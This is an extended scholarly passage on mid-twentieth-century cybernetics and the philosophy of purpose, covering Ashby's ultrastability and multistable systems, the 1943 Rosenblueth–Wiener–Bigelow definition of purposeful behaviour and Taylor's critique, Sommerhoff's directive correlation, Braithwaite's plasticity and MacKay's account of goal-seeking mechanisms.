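In Chapter 9, Ashby proposes that living organisms use ultrastability to adapt their learned behaviour. His first example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube and draws in food with its beating hairs. The zoologist H. S. Jennings let a cloud of carmine grains drift onto one. At first it carried on as usual. Then it bent to one side, and when the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beat of its hairs and threw them off. Next it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. After many contractions, it broke loose and swam away to make a new tube elsewhere.

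Jennings concluded that a harmful condition keeps changing an organism's behaviour until some change happens to bring relief. Ashby thought Jennings had seen the essential point but had given no physical reason why the changes stop at a favourable one. Ultrastability provides a reason, if *Stentor* contains step-functions whose critical values lie between its normal condition and the limits of survival.

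The comparison fits less well when it comes to the order of the reactions. Jennings reported that they usually came in a particular order, from mild to drastic. He also found that when the animal came out of its tube and met the grains again, it contracted at once instead of restarting the series. But in 9/4 Ashby defines trial and error so that each trial is merely different from the one before, and not specially related to it. Unlike the homeostat's random settings, *Stentor*'s ordered reactions do not match this definition. An inherited sequence of defences would explain the order better.

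The second example is a rat that the psychologist O. H. Mowrer put in a box with an electrified metal floor. Pressing a pedal stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the floor, and eventually it pressed the pedal. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby traced the circuit from the shock to the skin, through the brain, the muscles and the pedal, and back to the shock. He supposed that strong excitation makes step-functions in the brain jump, so that the links between skin and muscle keep changing until a shock makes the rat press the pedal. Nothing connects the pedal directly to the part of the brain that changes, yet the links that survive are suited to the pedal, just as the homeostat's setting suited the glass fibre.

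In work published in 1915, Marina found something similar after surgically crossing two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye, so that the muscle that used to turn it outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Ashby pointed out that the muscles are part of the cortex's environment, so a reversal there poses the same problem as a reversal in a lever. To explain the monkey's recovery, he had to assume that a failure of binocular vision excites the brain enough to make step-functions jump.

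These cases show that ultrastability could produce such behaviour, but Ashby claimed in 9/4 that organisms *must* be ultrastable. His argument concerns a pharmacologist who finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and quickens it in every test the next morning. Some variable must have stayed constant during the first day, changed overnight, and stayed constant again. Ashby's definition makes any such variable a step-function, whatever it consists of, so the reasoning is sound but establishes very little about the frog. He also defined ultrastability so that a determinate system needs only a good number of step-functions to qualify. But the system can be relied on to adapt only if its critical values lie between the animal's normal condition and the limits of survival. To show that they must lie there, he added the premises that the animal does adapt and that it does so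 by trial and error as he had defined it. A critic who thinks that animals do better than random trials will reject the second premise. Ashby also admitted in 10/1 that direct evidence of step-functions in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking", though he thought nobody had looked for them systematically.

### The cost of blind search

Ultrastability reduces how much a designer has to specify. Ashby noted that an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables becomes stable only if somebody correctly adjusts at least a thousand quantities. An ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six general specifications, such as that it has step-functions and that their critical values suit the limits of the essential variables. But the machine may take longer to become stable.

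Suppose that a share *p* of the settings is stable and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that the first success comes on trial *u* is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵘ⁻¹, so the mean number of trials is 1/*p*. The search takes ten trials on average if one setting in ten is stable, and a million if one in a million is. A failed trial does not help to choose the next one, so the search does not improve as it goes on.

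The share of stable settings may also be tiny when a system has to meet many demands at once. Ashby showed on the homeostat that a single setting can serve two environments. He repeatedly reversed one link, and the switches stopped at the first setting that was stable both ways. But if one setting in ten suits any given environment, and finding one takes a second on average, a setting that suits three environments would take about a minute and a half to find, and one that suits twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

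Large systems face the same problem even in a single environment. Ashby filled the equations of small linear systems with random numbers and tested them for stability. About a quarter of the two-variable systems were stable. He thought his results for larger systems proved little, but they suggested that stability is rare in large systems assembled at random. He concluded in 11/7 that a homeostat with as many parts as a human brain would have, for practical purposes, no chance of stability.

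A system takes far longer to stabilise if all its parts must succeed together than if they can succeed separately. In one of Ashby's illustrations, someone watches the last digits of passing cars' number-plates, hoping to see 0 to 9 in order. If the digits must appear on ten consecutive cars, the wait is about 10 billion cars. If the observer can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, it is about a hundred. The table applies the same comparison to a system of *N* = 1,000 variables, each with a chance *p* = 1/2 of becoming stable in any given second.

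| How the variables become stable | Average wait | With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | *N*/*p* | about 33 minutes |
| Each separately, all searching at once | grows only with the logarithm of *N* | about 11 seconds |

Ashby printed shorter times for the last two cases (8 minutes and half a second) and fifty cars instead of a hundred. These arithmetic slips do not affect his conclusion.

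### Adapting piece by piece

Ashby's remedy was to let a large system adapt in parts. If he divided it into many small ultrastable systems with no connections between them, each could find its own stable field and keep it while the others went on searching. This would also remove two other faults he had found in the homeostat. It is either adapted or not, so it cannot improve gradually, as a puppy does when it gets steadier on its legs day by day. It also usually loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to a second, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

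The parts of a brain are connected, however, so Ashby proposed connections that come and go. These depend on *part-functions*, which are variables that stay constant some of the time and fluctuate the rest, such as the pressure on a car's brake pedal during a journey. While a part-function is constant, it passes on no changes, so the parts on either side of it are temporarily independent. Ashby called a system of many ultrastable parts joined through part-functions *multistable*. When only a few of the system's variables are active at once, those few can become stable on their own. He argued that such a system will tend to adapt piecemeal wherever the environment allows, simply because a small group of variables becomes stable far sooner than a large one.

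Some tasks also have a natural order. A puppy has to learn to run before it can learn to catch rabbits. Ashby cites experiments by Wolfe and Cowles, whose chimpanzees learned to open boxes for tokens only after they had thoroughly learned to exchange tokens for fruit. If the earlier skill has become fixed, the later one adapts to it as part of the environment.

It is less clear how a multistable system could acquire new adaptations without spoiling its old ones. Ashby imagines a kitten that has learned to go right up to its warm mother when cold and right up to red meat when hungry. If it is both cold and hungry when it first sees a fire, it will tend to walk right up to that too. He expects the resulting injury to set off further changes until the habits work together. New learning can also interfere with old learning in people. In a memory experiment by Müller and Pilzecker, people who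 rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who spent the time on new learning recalled 26 per cent.

Ashby admitted in 18/6 that he had no rigorous proof that this process could co-ordinate billions of nerve cells. He relied on an analogy with evolution, which has co-ordinated the reflexes of the spinal cord by testing organisms, removing the failures and replacing them with random variants. A person also goes through a vast number of trials. Somebody who can cap a fountain pen without damaging the nib has already threaded needles, buttoned shirts and put keys into locks. The analogy suits a multistable system better than the homeostat. Evolution starts each generation from the survivors of the last, and a multistable system similarly keeps the parts that have become stable while the rest change, whereas a homeostat's next setting does not depend on the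 previous one.

Piecemeal adaptation also depends on the world having parts that an animal can deal with separately, and Ashby accepted that some environments may be too complex for any adaptation. The critical values must also be more local. In a multistable system, each part's step-functions respond only to that part's variables. A part can keep a good setting only if it has its own limits to settle within, so a single test of whether the whole animal is doing well would not be enough.

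Later work has broadly supported Ashby's account of what the homeostat can do. Franchi (2013), in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, simulated the machine with its two loops and random switching. He confirmed the overall results but found that the claims about its power to adapt needed to be "slightly weakened". Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, tested a suggestion in 9/8 that a mobile homeostat could seek bright light, and placed an unmodified homeostat in a simulated robot. It could keep the robot within range of a light, but took longer when units were added. Battle also obtained the result with a physical robot. These small tasks leave open whether the multistable system would work on the scale of a brain. David Vernon, in *Interpreting Ashby* (2013), a reply to Franchi, warned against treating the homeostat as an adequate model of the brain or as Ashby's last word on homeostasis.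 The later chapters of *Design for a Brain* support his warning, since they begin from the machine's failures.

### What the builder supplied

The homeostat learns to regulate without any future state acting as a cause. A switch moves because a magnet has just turned past 45° and the current has closed a relay. The stability that follows a few seconds later does not cause the move. A successful setting persists because nothing moves the switch again, and the machine has reached that setting only because the earlier ones failed. An account of the homeostat therefore does not presuppose a goal in sense 1.

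But the relay has to close at some angle, and the builder chose it. In another reply to Franchi, *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013), Inman Harvey distinguished the purposeless mechanism from the purposeful organism it models. In the homeostat, the critical values give the changes a direction, and the same blind switching would have led to a different result with different values.

Ashby made this point in 9/8, under the heading "The control of aim". Suppose that a machine's step-functions jump whenever a signal leaves the range from 0 to 10, and that the signal equals 5*a* − 20, where *a* is some quantity in the surroundings. The machine will settle only when it holds *a* between 4 and 6. If somebody changes the signal to 5*a* + 5, it will settle only when it holds *a* between −1 and 1. Ashby called the machine "5-seeking" in the first case and "0-seeking" in the second, though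 its step-functions work the same way in both.

A trainer can use the critical values without changing them. In one trial Ashby decided that whenever he pushed magnet 1, magnet 2 should move in the opposite direction. If it moved in the same direction, he "punished" the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its critical angle. After two punishments magnet 2 moved as he wished, and it continued to do so in later tests. Ashby alone chose the behaviour to teach, but he could teach it only because the machine already had critical values that he could force a magnet past.

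In animals, the genes have to supply the limits. Ashby suggested that natural selection could build up an ultrastable nervous system gradually, by favouring mutations that make a step-function jump before an essential variable reaches a dangerous value. To show what happens without this warning, he described Boyd and Nie's report of a seven-year-old girl who was healthy in most respects but could not feel pain. She had broken an arm at the age of one without complaint, and her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The heat damaged her skin but did not make her move away. Whether well-placed limits amount to a goal, for an animal or a machine, is a further question, but without them nothing would prompt either to change what it is doing.

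## Purpose defined by patterns of behaviour

Ashby tried to describe adaptive behaviour without the word "purpose". Other scientists of the 1940s and 1950s kept the word and redefined it. They held that an object has a purpose if its behaviour follows a certain observable pattern, so a purpose requires neither a mind nor a cause in the future. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow took this view in a 1943 paper. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

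Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object by recording what its surroundings do to it and what it does to them. They called this the behaviouristic method and contrasted it with "functional" study, which examines an object's internal structure. They knew that animals and machines differ greatly inside. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones, whereas a television receiver works like an eye with a single cone that scans the picture very fast. But they thought the broad classes of behaviour were the same in animals and machines, so a definition of purpose that ignored internal structure could cover both a cat and a torpedo.

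### The classification of 1943

The paper sorts behaviour by a series of questions. Each question applies only to the behaviour that received a "yes" to the one before.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | active | passive, such as a thrown stone or a soaring bird |
| Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | purposeful | purposeless, such as the running of a clock |
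| Do signals from the goal guide the object on its way? | "teleological", such as a torpedo that seeks its target | non-teleological, such as a frog snapping at a fly |
| Does the object aim at a future position? | predictive, such as a cat running to where a mouse will be | non-predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

Predictions also differ in order, according to the number of paths they involve. The cat has to anticipate only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to anticipate both the target's path and the stone's.

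Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A torpedo's goal, for example, is to be in the same place as its target ship. By this definition a clock has no goal, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards a final condition. A gun has no goal either, because someone can fire it at random.

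The third question separates purpose from teleology, a term the paper uses only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A frog's tongue moves too fast for such feedback, because the strike ends before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

The paper asserts that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then describes purposeful behaviour that has none. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act but continues to guide only some of them. This fits the frog, which sees the fly before it strikes, but not another of the paper's examples, a machine set to run into a lamp although it is insensitive to light. That machine never receives a signal from the lamp, and only the person who set it knew where the lamp was.

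Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted a larger weakness in their definition. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they said this was so vague as to be "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because they thought it useful.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this vagueness in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He examined the definitions one at a time and found that they cover far too much. The paper he was criticising defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. By that definition, Taylor pointed out, a static object "exhibits behavior" if other things move around it. The paper also never defines "correlation", and in ordinary use two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, as any two objects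 do.

Suppose a car runs out of petrol beside a church. The car supplied its own energy, has reached a final condition, and stands in a definite spatial relation to the church. The car meets all the stated requirements for a purpose, yet nobody would conclude that it was trying to get to the church. Someone might object that we cannot seriously interpret the car's journey in that way, but then the definition would depend on our already knowing which interpretations are correct, which is what the definition was supposed to determine.

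Taylor also tried to show that adding negative feedback would not help. He took the term to mean that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose that behaviour. A compass needle seems to meet this description, because it swings back when pushed away from north.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* (1950), complaining that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". Yet, as von Glasersfeld (1990) reports in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, they thought it desirable to call the compass needle's behaviour purposeful, with the resting orientation as its goal, even though they classed it as passive. This changed their classification, which had allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful. Nahas notes that the revised version also makes a weighted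 roulette wheel purposeful. In 1943 the roulette wheel had been the standard example of a machine built to have no purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept such cases because they insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", and not from any study of the object's structure. Their example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, was a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They argued that our analysis of the car's behaviour would be much the same whether a human being or a mechanism was steering.

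The example is persuasive because we imagine the man dodging and the car turning after him. If the car had driven straight and hit him, we would not know whether it was chasing him. A chase differs from an accident in what the car would have done if the man had gone the other way, and the 1943 definition of a goal does not include this.

Von Glasersfeld thinks the compass was a misleading example. The magnetic field alone determines where the needle settles, just as the wind determines where a weathervane points. A feedback device's response depends on how the incoming signal compares with an internal reference value, so the same signal can produce different responses. This difference separates a thermostat from a compass, but identifying it requires looking inside the object, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had ruled out.

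Taylor was not satisfied either. He suspected that one cannot identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes, since any state that results could be called the goal. He explained purposeful action by the agent's desires and beliefs. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

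Taylor also noticed that the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed the thesis thirty-three years earlier, using the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry set out to study purpose as "an objective phenomenon", but he doubted that self-correction was enough for purpose. According to Nahas, Perry argued that when a response cancels a change in the environment, nothing is gained by adding that the response happened *in order to* cancel it. He thought it appropriate to speak of means and ends only when learning is involved. An animal that tries one action after another must have some tendency that keeps it trying and determines what counts as success.

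A thermostat has no purpose by Perry's standard, but the homeostat is harder to classify. Its critical angle of 45° keeps the switches moving and determines when they stop, which is roughly the double role Perry described. But Perry also required that the animal adopt an action because it suits the end, whereas a homeostat keeps a setting only because nothing dislodges it.

### Directive correlation

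In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff replaced the vague word "correlation" with an exact term, *directive correlation*. He defined it as a relation between a response, the circumstances it has to deal with, and a later result. The definition concerns what would happen across a range of cases, so a single success cannot satisfy it.

It involves three times. At the first, some variable *c* has one of a range of possible values. Sommerhoff called it the *coenetic variable*, from the Greek for "common", because it affects two things at once. At the second time there is a response, *f*(*c*), and a state of the surroundings, *g*(*c*), both of which depend on *c*. At the third time a certain result *G* either occurs or does not. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to *G*, if three conditions hold:

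- changing *c* within the range changes both *f*(*c*) and *g*(*c*);
- for every *c* in the range, *f*(*c*) and *g*(*c*) together bring about *G*;
- a response that belongs to one value of *c*, combined with surroundings that belong to another, does not bring about *G*.

For example, suppose an anti-aircraft gun fires at a plane flying in a straight line at a steady speed of *c* metres per second. Radar measures this speed as the plane passes a certain point, and the shell takes ten seconds to arrive. The plane will then be 10*c* metres past the point, so *g*(*c*) = 10*c*. The predictor multiplies the measured speed by ten and aims the gun that many metres past the point, so *f*(*c*) = 10*c* too. The result *G* is a hit. This table shows what happens with each combination of speed and aim.

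| Speed of plane | Position after 10 s | Gun aimed at 1,000 m | Gun aimed at 1,500 m | Gun aimed at 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 1,000 m | hit | 500 m ahead | 1,000 m ahead |
| 150 m/s | 1,500 m | 500 m behind | hit | 500 m ahead |
| 200 m/s | 2,000 m | 1,000 m behind | 500 m behind | hit |

The predictor always picks the aim that gives a hit. A gun rusted in place, pointing at 1,500 metres, also hits a plane that comes over at 150 metres a second, because both guns then fire in the same direction. An observer who saw only that plane could not tell the guns apart. They differ in the other two rows, where the rusted gun misses and the predictor's gun hits.

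This deals with the car that stopped beside the church. With more petrol, the car would have stopped further on, but the church would have stayed where it was. No variable changes both positions so as to keep the car and the church together.

Directive correlation also comes in degrees, depending on how wide the range is. If the gun cannot swing beyond 2,500 metres, its aim matches the plane's position only for speeds up to 250 metres a second. A better mounting would extend the range by a measurable amount.

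Sommerhoff's definition does not require feedback. Nothing corrects the shell after it leaves the barrel, or the frog's tongue during the strike. The fly's position just before the strike affects both where the fly will be and where the tongue goes, and over some range of positions the tongue hits the fly. Sommerhoff therefore had a clear reason to count the frog's strike as directed, which Rosenblueth and colleagues lacked.

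Sommerhoff applied the same definition over longer periods, to learning and to evolution. The homeostat's three-unit trial shows how the definition applies to learning. After Ashby reversed one link by hand, the switch made the magnets stable again by reversing another. The position of Ashby's hand control was the coenetic variable, because it determined the first link directly and the second through the switch's search.

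### Ashby's translation

Ashby recognised his own idea in Sommerhoff's. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treats regulation as a game. A disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator chooses the column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator succeeds if its choices keep the outcome within the acceptable set η, whatever the disturbance. In the gun's table, for example, η contains only hits. Ashby matches Sommerhoff's terms with his own in section 11/12. The last two columns of the table below apply the terms to the gun and to the cat by the fire.

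| Sommerhoff | Ashby | Gun | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| coenetic variable | disturbance | speed of the plane | strength of the fire |
| response | response | where the gun points | where the cat sits |
| environmental circumstances | the table that turns disturbance and response into an outcome | where the plane is when the shell arrives | how much heat reaches each distance |
| subsequent occurrence | outcome | a hit | skin at 33°C |

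The third row is the loosest match, because Sommerhoff's circumstances vary from case to case, whereas Ashby's table is a fixed rule covering all the cases. The same behaviour still succeeds under both descriptions.

The translation shows how close a theory that avoided purpose had come to one meant to define it. It also shows that the gun's predictor responds to the disturbance itself and can be right the first time, while a cat that moves only when its skin feels too hot is responding to an error that has already occurred. The cat's skin temperature therefore cannot stay perfectly constant. Ashby devoted a separate chapter to such error-controlled regulators.

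Sommerhoff's definition does not determine which result is the goal. Suppose that a fault makes the predictor aim 100 metres too short every time. It now aims at 1,400 metres for a speed of 150 metres a second, and at 1,900 metres for a speed of 200. The gun always misses, but its aim is still perfectly matched to the plane's position with respect to another result, a shell that bursts 100 metres behind the tail. All three conditions hold for that result. We call it a fault rather than a goal because we know that anti-aircraft guns are meant to hit planes.

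Sommerhoff could answer that he had defined a relation with respect to a stated result, and that whether the relation holds does not depend on what anyone thinks. That is true, and it is an advance on "may be interpreted". But Taylor's suspicion still applies in a narrower form, since an observer has to state the result.

### Plasticity

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite asked how a later event could help to explain an earlier one without causing it. He found the answer in what he called *plasticity*, the ability of a system to reach the same end in different circumstances, often by different routes. A thesis by Gwen Andrew describes plasticity in much the same way and treats it as the distinctive criterion of teleological explanation.

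Braithwaite made the idea precise with sets. Whether a system in a given initial state reaches an end *G* depends on the circumstances it meets. He defined the system's *variancy* with respect to *G* as the collection of all sets of circumstances that lead to *G*. The system is plastic if its variancy has more than one member, and the larger the variancy, the more plastic the system.

Sommerhoff later gave the example, which von Glasersfeld repeats, of a rat that has learned its way through a maze to a box of food. If somebody floods the maze, the rat will swim to the box. Swimming and running use different movements, so the rat cannot have learned merely a chain of muscular responses. Its variancy with respect to the food box includes both dry and flooded mazes. Sommerhoff concluded that experimenters who list an animal's "responses" are really listing its goals.

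Plasticity explains why mentioning the end can be useful. Someone who has often seen the cat reach a comfortable distance from the fire may predict that it will be there by nine o'clock, without knowing where it is now or what furniture is in the way. Braithwaite thought that teleological explanations are worth having in just this situation. If we had worked out the variancy from full knowledge of the cat's nerves and muscles, we could predict each step directly, and mentioning the comfortable spot would add nothing.

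Plasticity is a weaker requirement than directive correlation, because it depends only on how many circumstances lead to the end, not on whether a response has been matched to them. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its variancy is large. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later added a condition about which variables can change independently, to exclude such cases. Without some such condition, Braithwaite's definition is about as broad as the one that included the compass needle.

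### What these definitions presuppose

All these writers reject a goal in sense 1, a future state that causes a present act. In Sommerhoff's definition, the cause comes before the result. Braithwaite's explanations refer to a later event but rely on ordinary causal chains leading up to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues went further and declared purposefulness "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this needlessly radical, since one can deny that a goal is a cause without making purpose independent of causes. The most charitable reading of their claim, which Nahas also favours, is that causes belong to the study of an object's internal workings and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour.

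The behavioural definitions presuppose a goal in sense 2, in which someone must name a target before the definition applies. Rosenblueth and colleagues refer to the final state "interpreted as the purpose", and Sommerhoff and Braithwaite both define their terms with respect to a stated *G*. Ashby's definition of adaptation also needs a target region, but he offered a way to find it, by observing which changes destroy the animal. The behavioural definitions include no such procedure, so they apply more widely, to torpedoes and guns as well as cats, and depend more on the observer's choice of target.

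None of them assumes that the end is good for the system (sense 3). In the 1943 classification, a torpedo is a model of purposeful behaviour, even though it blows itself up when it reaches its target.

This family of definitions is least secure on sense 4, in which something inside the system stands for the target. Officially the definitions exclude this sense, because they refer only to behaviour and its results. Rosenblueth and colleagues placed the goal outside the object and wrote of "signals from the goal", which led the philosopher Israel Scheffler to ask about goals that are absent. But when they defended the concept of purpose against the charge of vagueness, they appealed to something internal. They argued that a person who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and that this purpose is "a physiological fact". An experimenter who stimulates the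 motor cortex can make the arm move, they wrote, but does not "trip a purpose" as the person does. If that is right, two arms could make the same movement when only one had a purpose behind it, and a record of the movement alone would not show which one.

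## MacKay's account of goals as information processing

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that the purpose behind lifting a glass is a physiological fact, but their definitions did not specify what a physiologist should look for. Donald MacKay filled this gap by working out what a system must contain to pursue a goal. It has to register its present situation, compare this with a standard, and use the result to choose what to do next. Someone who traced the signals behind a movement could then find out whether the movement served a goal.

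MacKay was already discussing "artificial goal-seeking mechanisms" in November 1950, when he read a paper to a group of philosophers of science. In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, he asked how far an artificial organism could match the human activities from which we infer that other people have minds. He explained the basic principle more fully two years later, in a lecture to the Victoria Institute, a London philosophical society with a Christian outlook. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1953) preferred "artefact" to "machine" because people had come to use "machine" for something that, more or less by definition, cannot form its own purposes.

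### The parts of a goal-directed system

MacKay's first example in the lecture is an electric heater controlled by a thermostat. As the room warms, the mercury in a thermometer rises to a preset level, where it pushes open a switch and cuts off the heat. When the room cools a little, the mercury falls and the switch closes. MacKay identified the system's basic "goal" as matching the mercury to the preset level, "wherever that may be". If somebody raises the preset level, the heater comes on and stays on until the room reaches the new temperature.

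He thought that engineers could extend this principle to any mechanism they want to act as if it had a purpose. They have to give it receptors that register how far it is from its goal, and a way to calculate what to try next to get closer. A goal-directed system therefore needs four parts, shown here for a heater with a criterion of 20°C in a room at 17°C.

| Part | What it does | In the heater |
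|---|---|---|
| receptor | registers the situation | the thermometer reads 17°C |
| goal criterion | provides the standard | the switch is set at 20°C |
| evaluator | computes the mismatch | 3°C too cold |
| selector | picks an action likely to reduce the mismatch | turns the heat on |

In this heater one switch serves as both evaluator and selector, since the circuit is closed whenever the mercury is below the contact. The two functions are easier to tell apart in a guided missile, another of MacKay's examples. If its receptors place the target 300 metres to the left, the missile still has to convert that figure into a fin movement.

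A system with all four parts seeks a goal only if its selector is also connected the right way round. Ashby's backwards autopilot has all four, but its actions increase the mismatch. It therefore fails MacKay's description of a goal-seeking system, in which feedback signals drive the system to *minimise* the interval between its present state and its preset one. He added that the system must do this against opposing influences, within limits. If someone opens a window, the heater has to run for longer, and if the target turns, the missile has to turn after it.

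### A heater that misreads the room

Suppose a fault makes the thermometer read 20°C when the room is at 17°C. The mismatch is now zero, so the heater switches off, although the room is three degrees too cold for the people in it.

The outcome depends on the kind of fault. If the thermometer always reads three degrees too high, the room will cool slightly, the reading will drop below 20°C, and the heater will come on again. If the thermometer is stuck at 20°C, the heater will never come on. This table shows where each heater ends up when it is 5°C outdoors.

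| Thermometer | Reading | Room | Does the heater still respond to an open window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | 20°C | 20°C | yes |
| always 3°C too high | 20°C | 17°C | yes |
| stuck | 20°C | 5°C | no |

The reading is 20°C in every row, but the room temperature varies from 5°C to 20°C. The heater therefore controls the reading, and it controls the room temperature only to the extent that the thermometer follows it. When the thermometer is stuck, the heater does not control even the reading, which stays at 20°C whatever the heater does. MacKay's wording allows for this, since he located the goal in the level of the mercury rather than the warmth of the room.

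The faulty heaters also show a difference between MacKay's test and Ashby's. If room temperature is the essential variable, with limits of 19°C and 21°C, the heater whose thermometer reads too high fails Ashby's definition because it holds the room at 17°C. By MacKay's test, it is as goal-directed as it was before the fault, since a mismatch still drives its actions and they still remove it.

A system can also be stable without having a goal in MacKay's sense. A deep cellar may stay between 19°C and 21°C all year because the surrounding rock warms it when it cools and cools it when it warms. It returns to its usual temperature after a disturbance, so it is stable within the limits. But nothing in the cellar registers the temperature or compares it with a standard, so it has no goal on MacKay's account.

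Ashby would not have disputed the facts about the heater. His own "5-seeking" machine became "0-seeking" in the same way, when somebody changed the signal it received. But he defined success by what happens to the variables on which survival depends, regardless of what the animal's receptors register. The two accounts are most useful together when the registered value is a poor guide to survival, as it was for the girl who leaned against a hot stove without feeling pain. By Ashby's definition, this was bad for her because her skin temperature had left its limits. MacKay's analysis adds that she didn't move because her nervous system had registered no mismatch.

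### What makes a part a criterion?

MacKay would have had no reason to deny a sceptic's suspicion that "criterion" is just another word for "goal", since he was trying to say what a goal is. The suspicion would damage his account only if he needed some further purpose to explain the criterion, and for the heater he does not seem to need one. The heater's criterion is the position of a metal contact, which is there before the room gets warm and has ordinary effects on the current. It is a goal in sense 4, something inside the system that stands for the target, and it involves no backward causation.

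It is harder to say why that piece of metal is a criterion and the glass tube beside it is not. MacKay's remark about raising the preset level suggests an experiment in which we change one part of the heater at a time and see whether the room settles at a different temperature. Moving the contact changes that temperature, while a more powerful heating element only warms the room faster.

Unfortunately, altering the thermometer also changes where the room settles, as the faulty heater showed. Let *T* be the room temperature, *c* the criterion and *b* the thermometer's constant error. The mismatch is then

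*c* − (*T* + *b*)

This equals 17 − *T* whether the criterion is 20 and the error is 3, or the criterion is 17 and there is no error. The evaluator's output is the same in both cases, so we cannot distinguish the criterion from the reading by the experiment alone.

The reading and the contact do differ in how they are connected to the room. When the heater warms the room, the reading changes and the contact stays where it is. A criterion can therefore be defined as an input to the comparison that helps determine where the system settles and that the system does not change by acting on its surroundings. Engineers could check whether an input fits this definition without knowing what the heater's maker wanted, and to that extent the criterion is a physical fact.

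But the physical facts do not settle whether the thermometer is wrong. The heater behaves the same way whether we say that the thermometer reads three degrees too high or that the dial reads 20 when it should read 17. We can choose between these descriptions if the same thermometer also controls a frost alarm that should go off at 5°C but goes off at 2°C, because a single fault in the thermometer then explains both errors. Even so, calling either one an error assumes that the thermometer is supposed to indicate the temperature of the room, and the definition of a criterion does not supply that assumption.

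MacKay's account still leaves less to the observer than Sommerhoff's did. An observer of Sommerhoff's anti-aircraft gun had to state which result counted as the goal, so a gun that always fired 100 metres behind the plane was perfectly matched to the goal of firing 100 metres behind it. MacKay instead looks for what the gun compares. A gun that picks up radar echoes from both the plane and its own bursting shells will register the 100 metres as a mismatch and correct it, whatever result the observer has in mind.

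In the discussion of the lecture, Gordon Barnes raised a harder case, a series running from MacKay's most elaborate artefact down to a thermostat and finally a cork bobbing on water. He argued that one must either credit all of them with minds or say at what point in the series mental concepts begin to apply. MacKay replied that the dilemma was illusory, because we can tell a bearded chin from a beardless one without being able to say where in a series of increasingly hairy chins the beard begins.

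This is a good reply about vague boundaries, but it does not show that the cork lacks a criterion. The force on a cork is the difference between its weight and the upward push of the water. The push changes as the cork moves, but the weight doesn't. Putting a coin on the cork makes it settle lower, so the weight behaves much like the contact in the thermostat. The cork lacks a *signal*. The difference between weight and push moves the cork directly, whereas the mercury in a thermostat only opens and closes a switch, which an electrician could connect to a cooler, a bell or nothing. MacKay's account needs this contrast between a force that does the work and a signal that controls it, because otherwise anything that floats would have a goal.

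The criterion doesn't have to be good for the system either. A heater set at 60°C has a criterion just as one set at 20°C does. J. T. Aitken, another contributor to the discussion, supposed that a machine that learns from experience would be unlikely to "commit suicide" and would choose what was most advantageous to itself, "so to speak". Nothing in MacKay's account supports this. A machine that learns from signals of success learns whatever behaviour produces those signals, and if they don't register damage, it may learn to wreck itself.

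### Learning from success and failure

MacKay illustrates learning with an imaginary typewriter that has 5,000 keys, one for each word in its vocabulary. At first it punches keys at random and produces a meaningless jumble. Its output would make more sense if the probability of each word depended on the words before it. After "eaten my", for example, the machine should favour words for food.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 5,000 words name foods. If every key is equally likely, the chance of a food word after "eaten my" is 1 in 100. If the machine makes each food word a hundred times as likely as each non-food word, the chance rises to about 1 in 2, though the machine still chooses at random.

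MacKay remarked that supplying all these weights by hand would take an enormous amount of labour. Even if only the last two words mattered, there would be 25 million pairs of preceding words, each with 5,000 weights, or 125 billion weights in all. He therefore proposed that the machine should acquire the weights itself. It would receive signals showing whether its latest sequence was meaningful, which would make successful sequences more probable and failures less so. He said the simplest way to provide these signals would be to sit beside the machine as one would with a child. In principle, the machine could also extract these signals from a large supply of ordinary English text.

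MacKay compared this process to natural selection, just as Ashby had done for the homeostat. Unlike the homeostat, the typewriter can improve gradually, because every success or failure changes the odds for later attempts.

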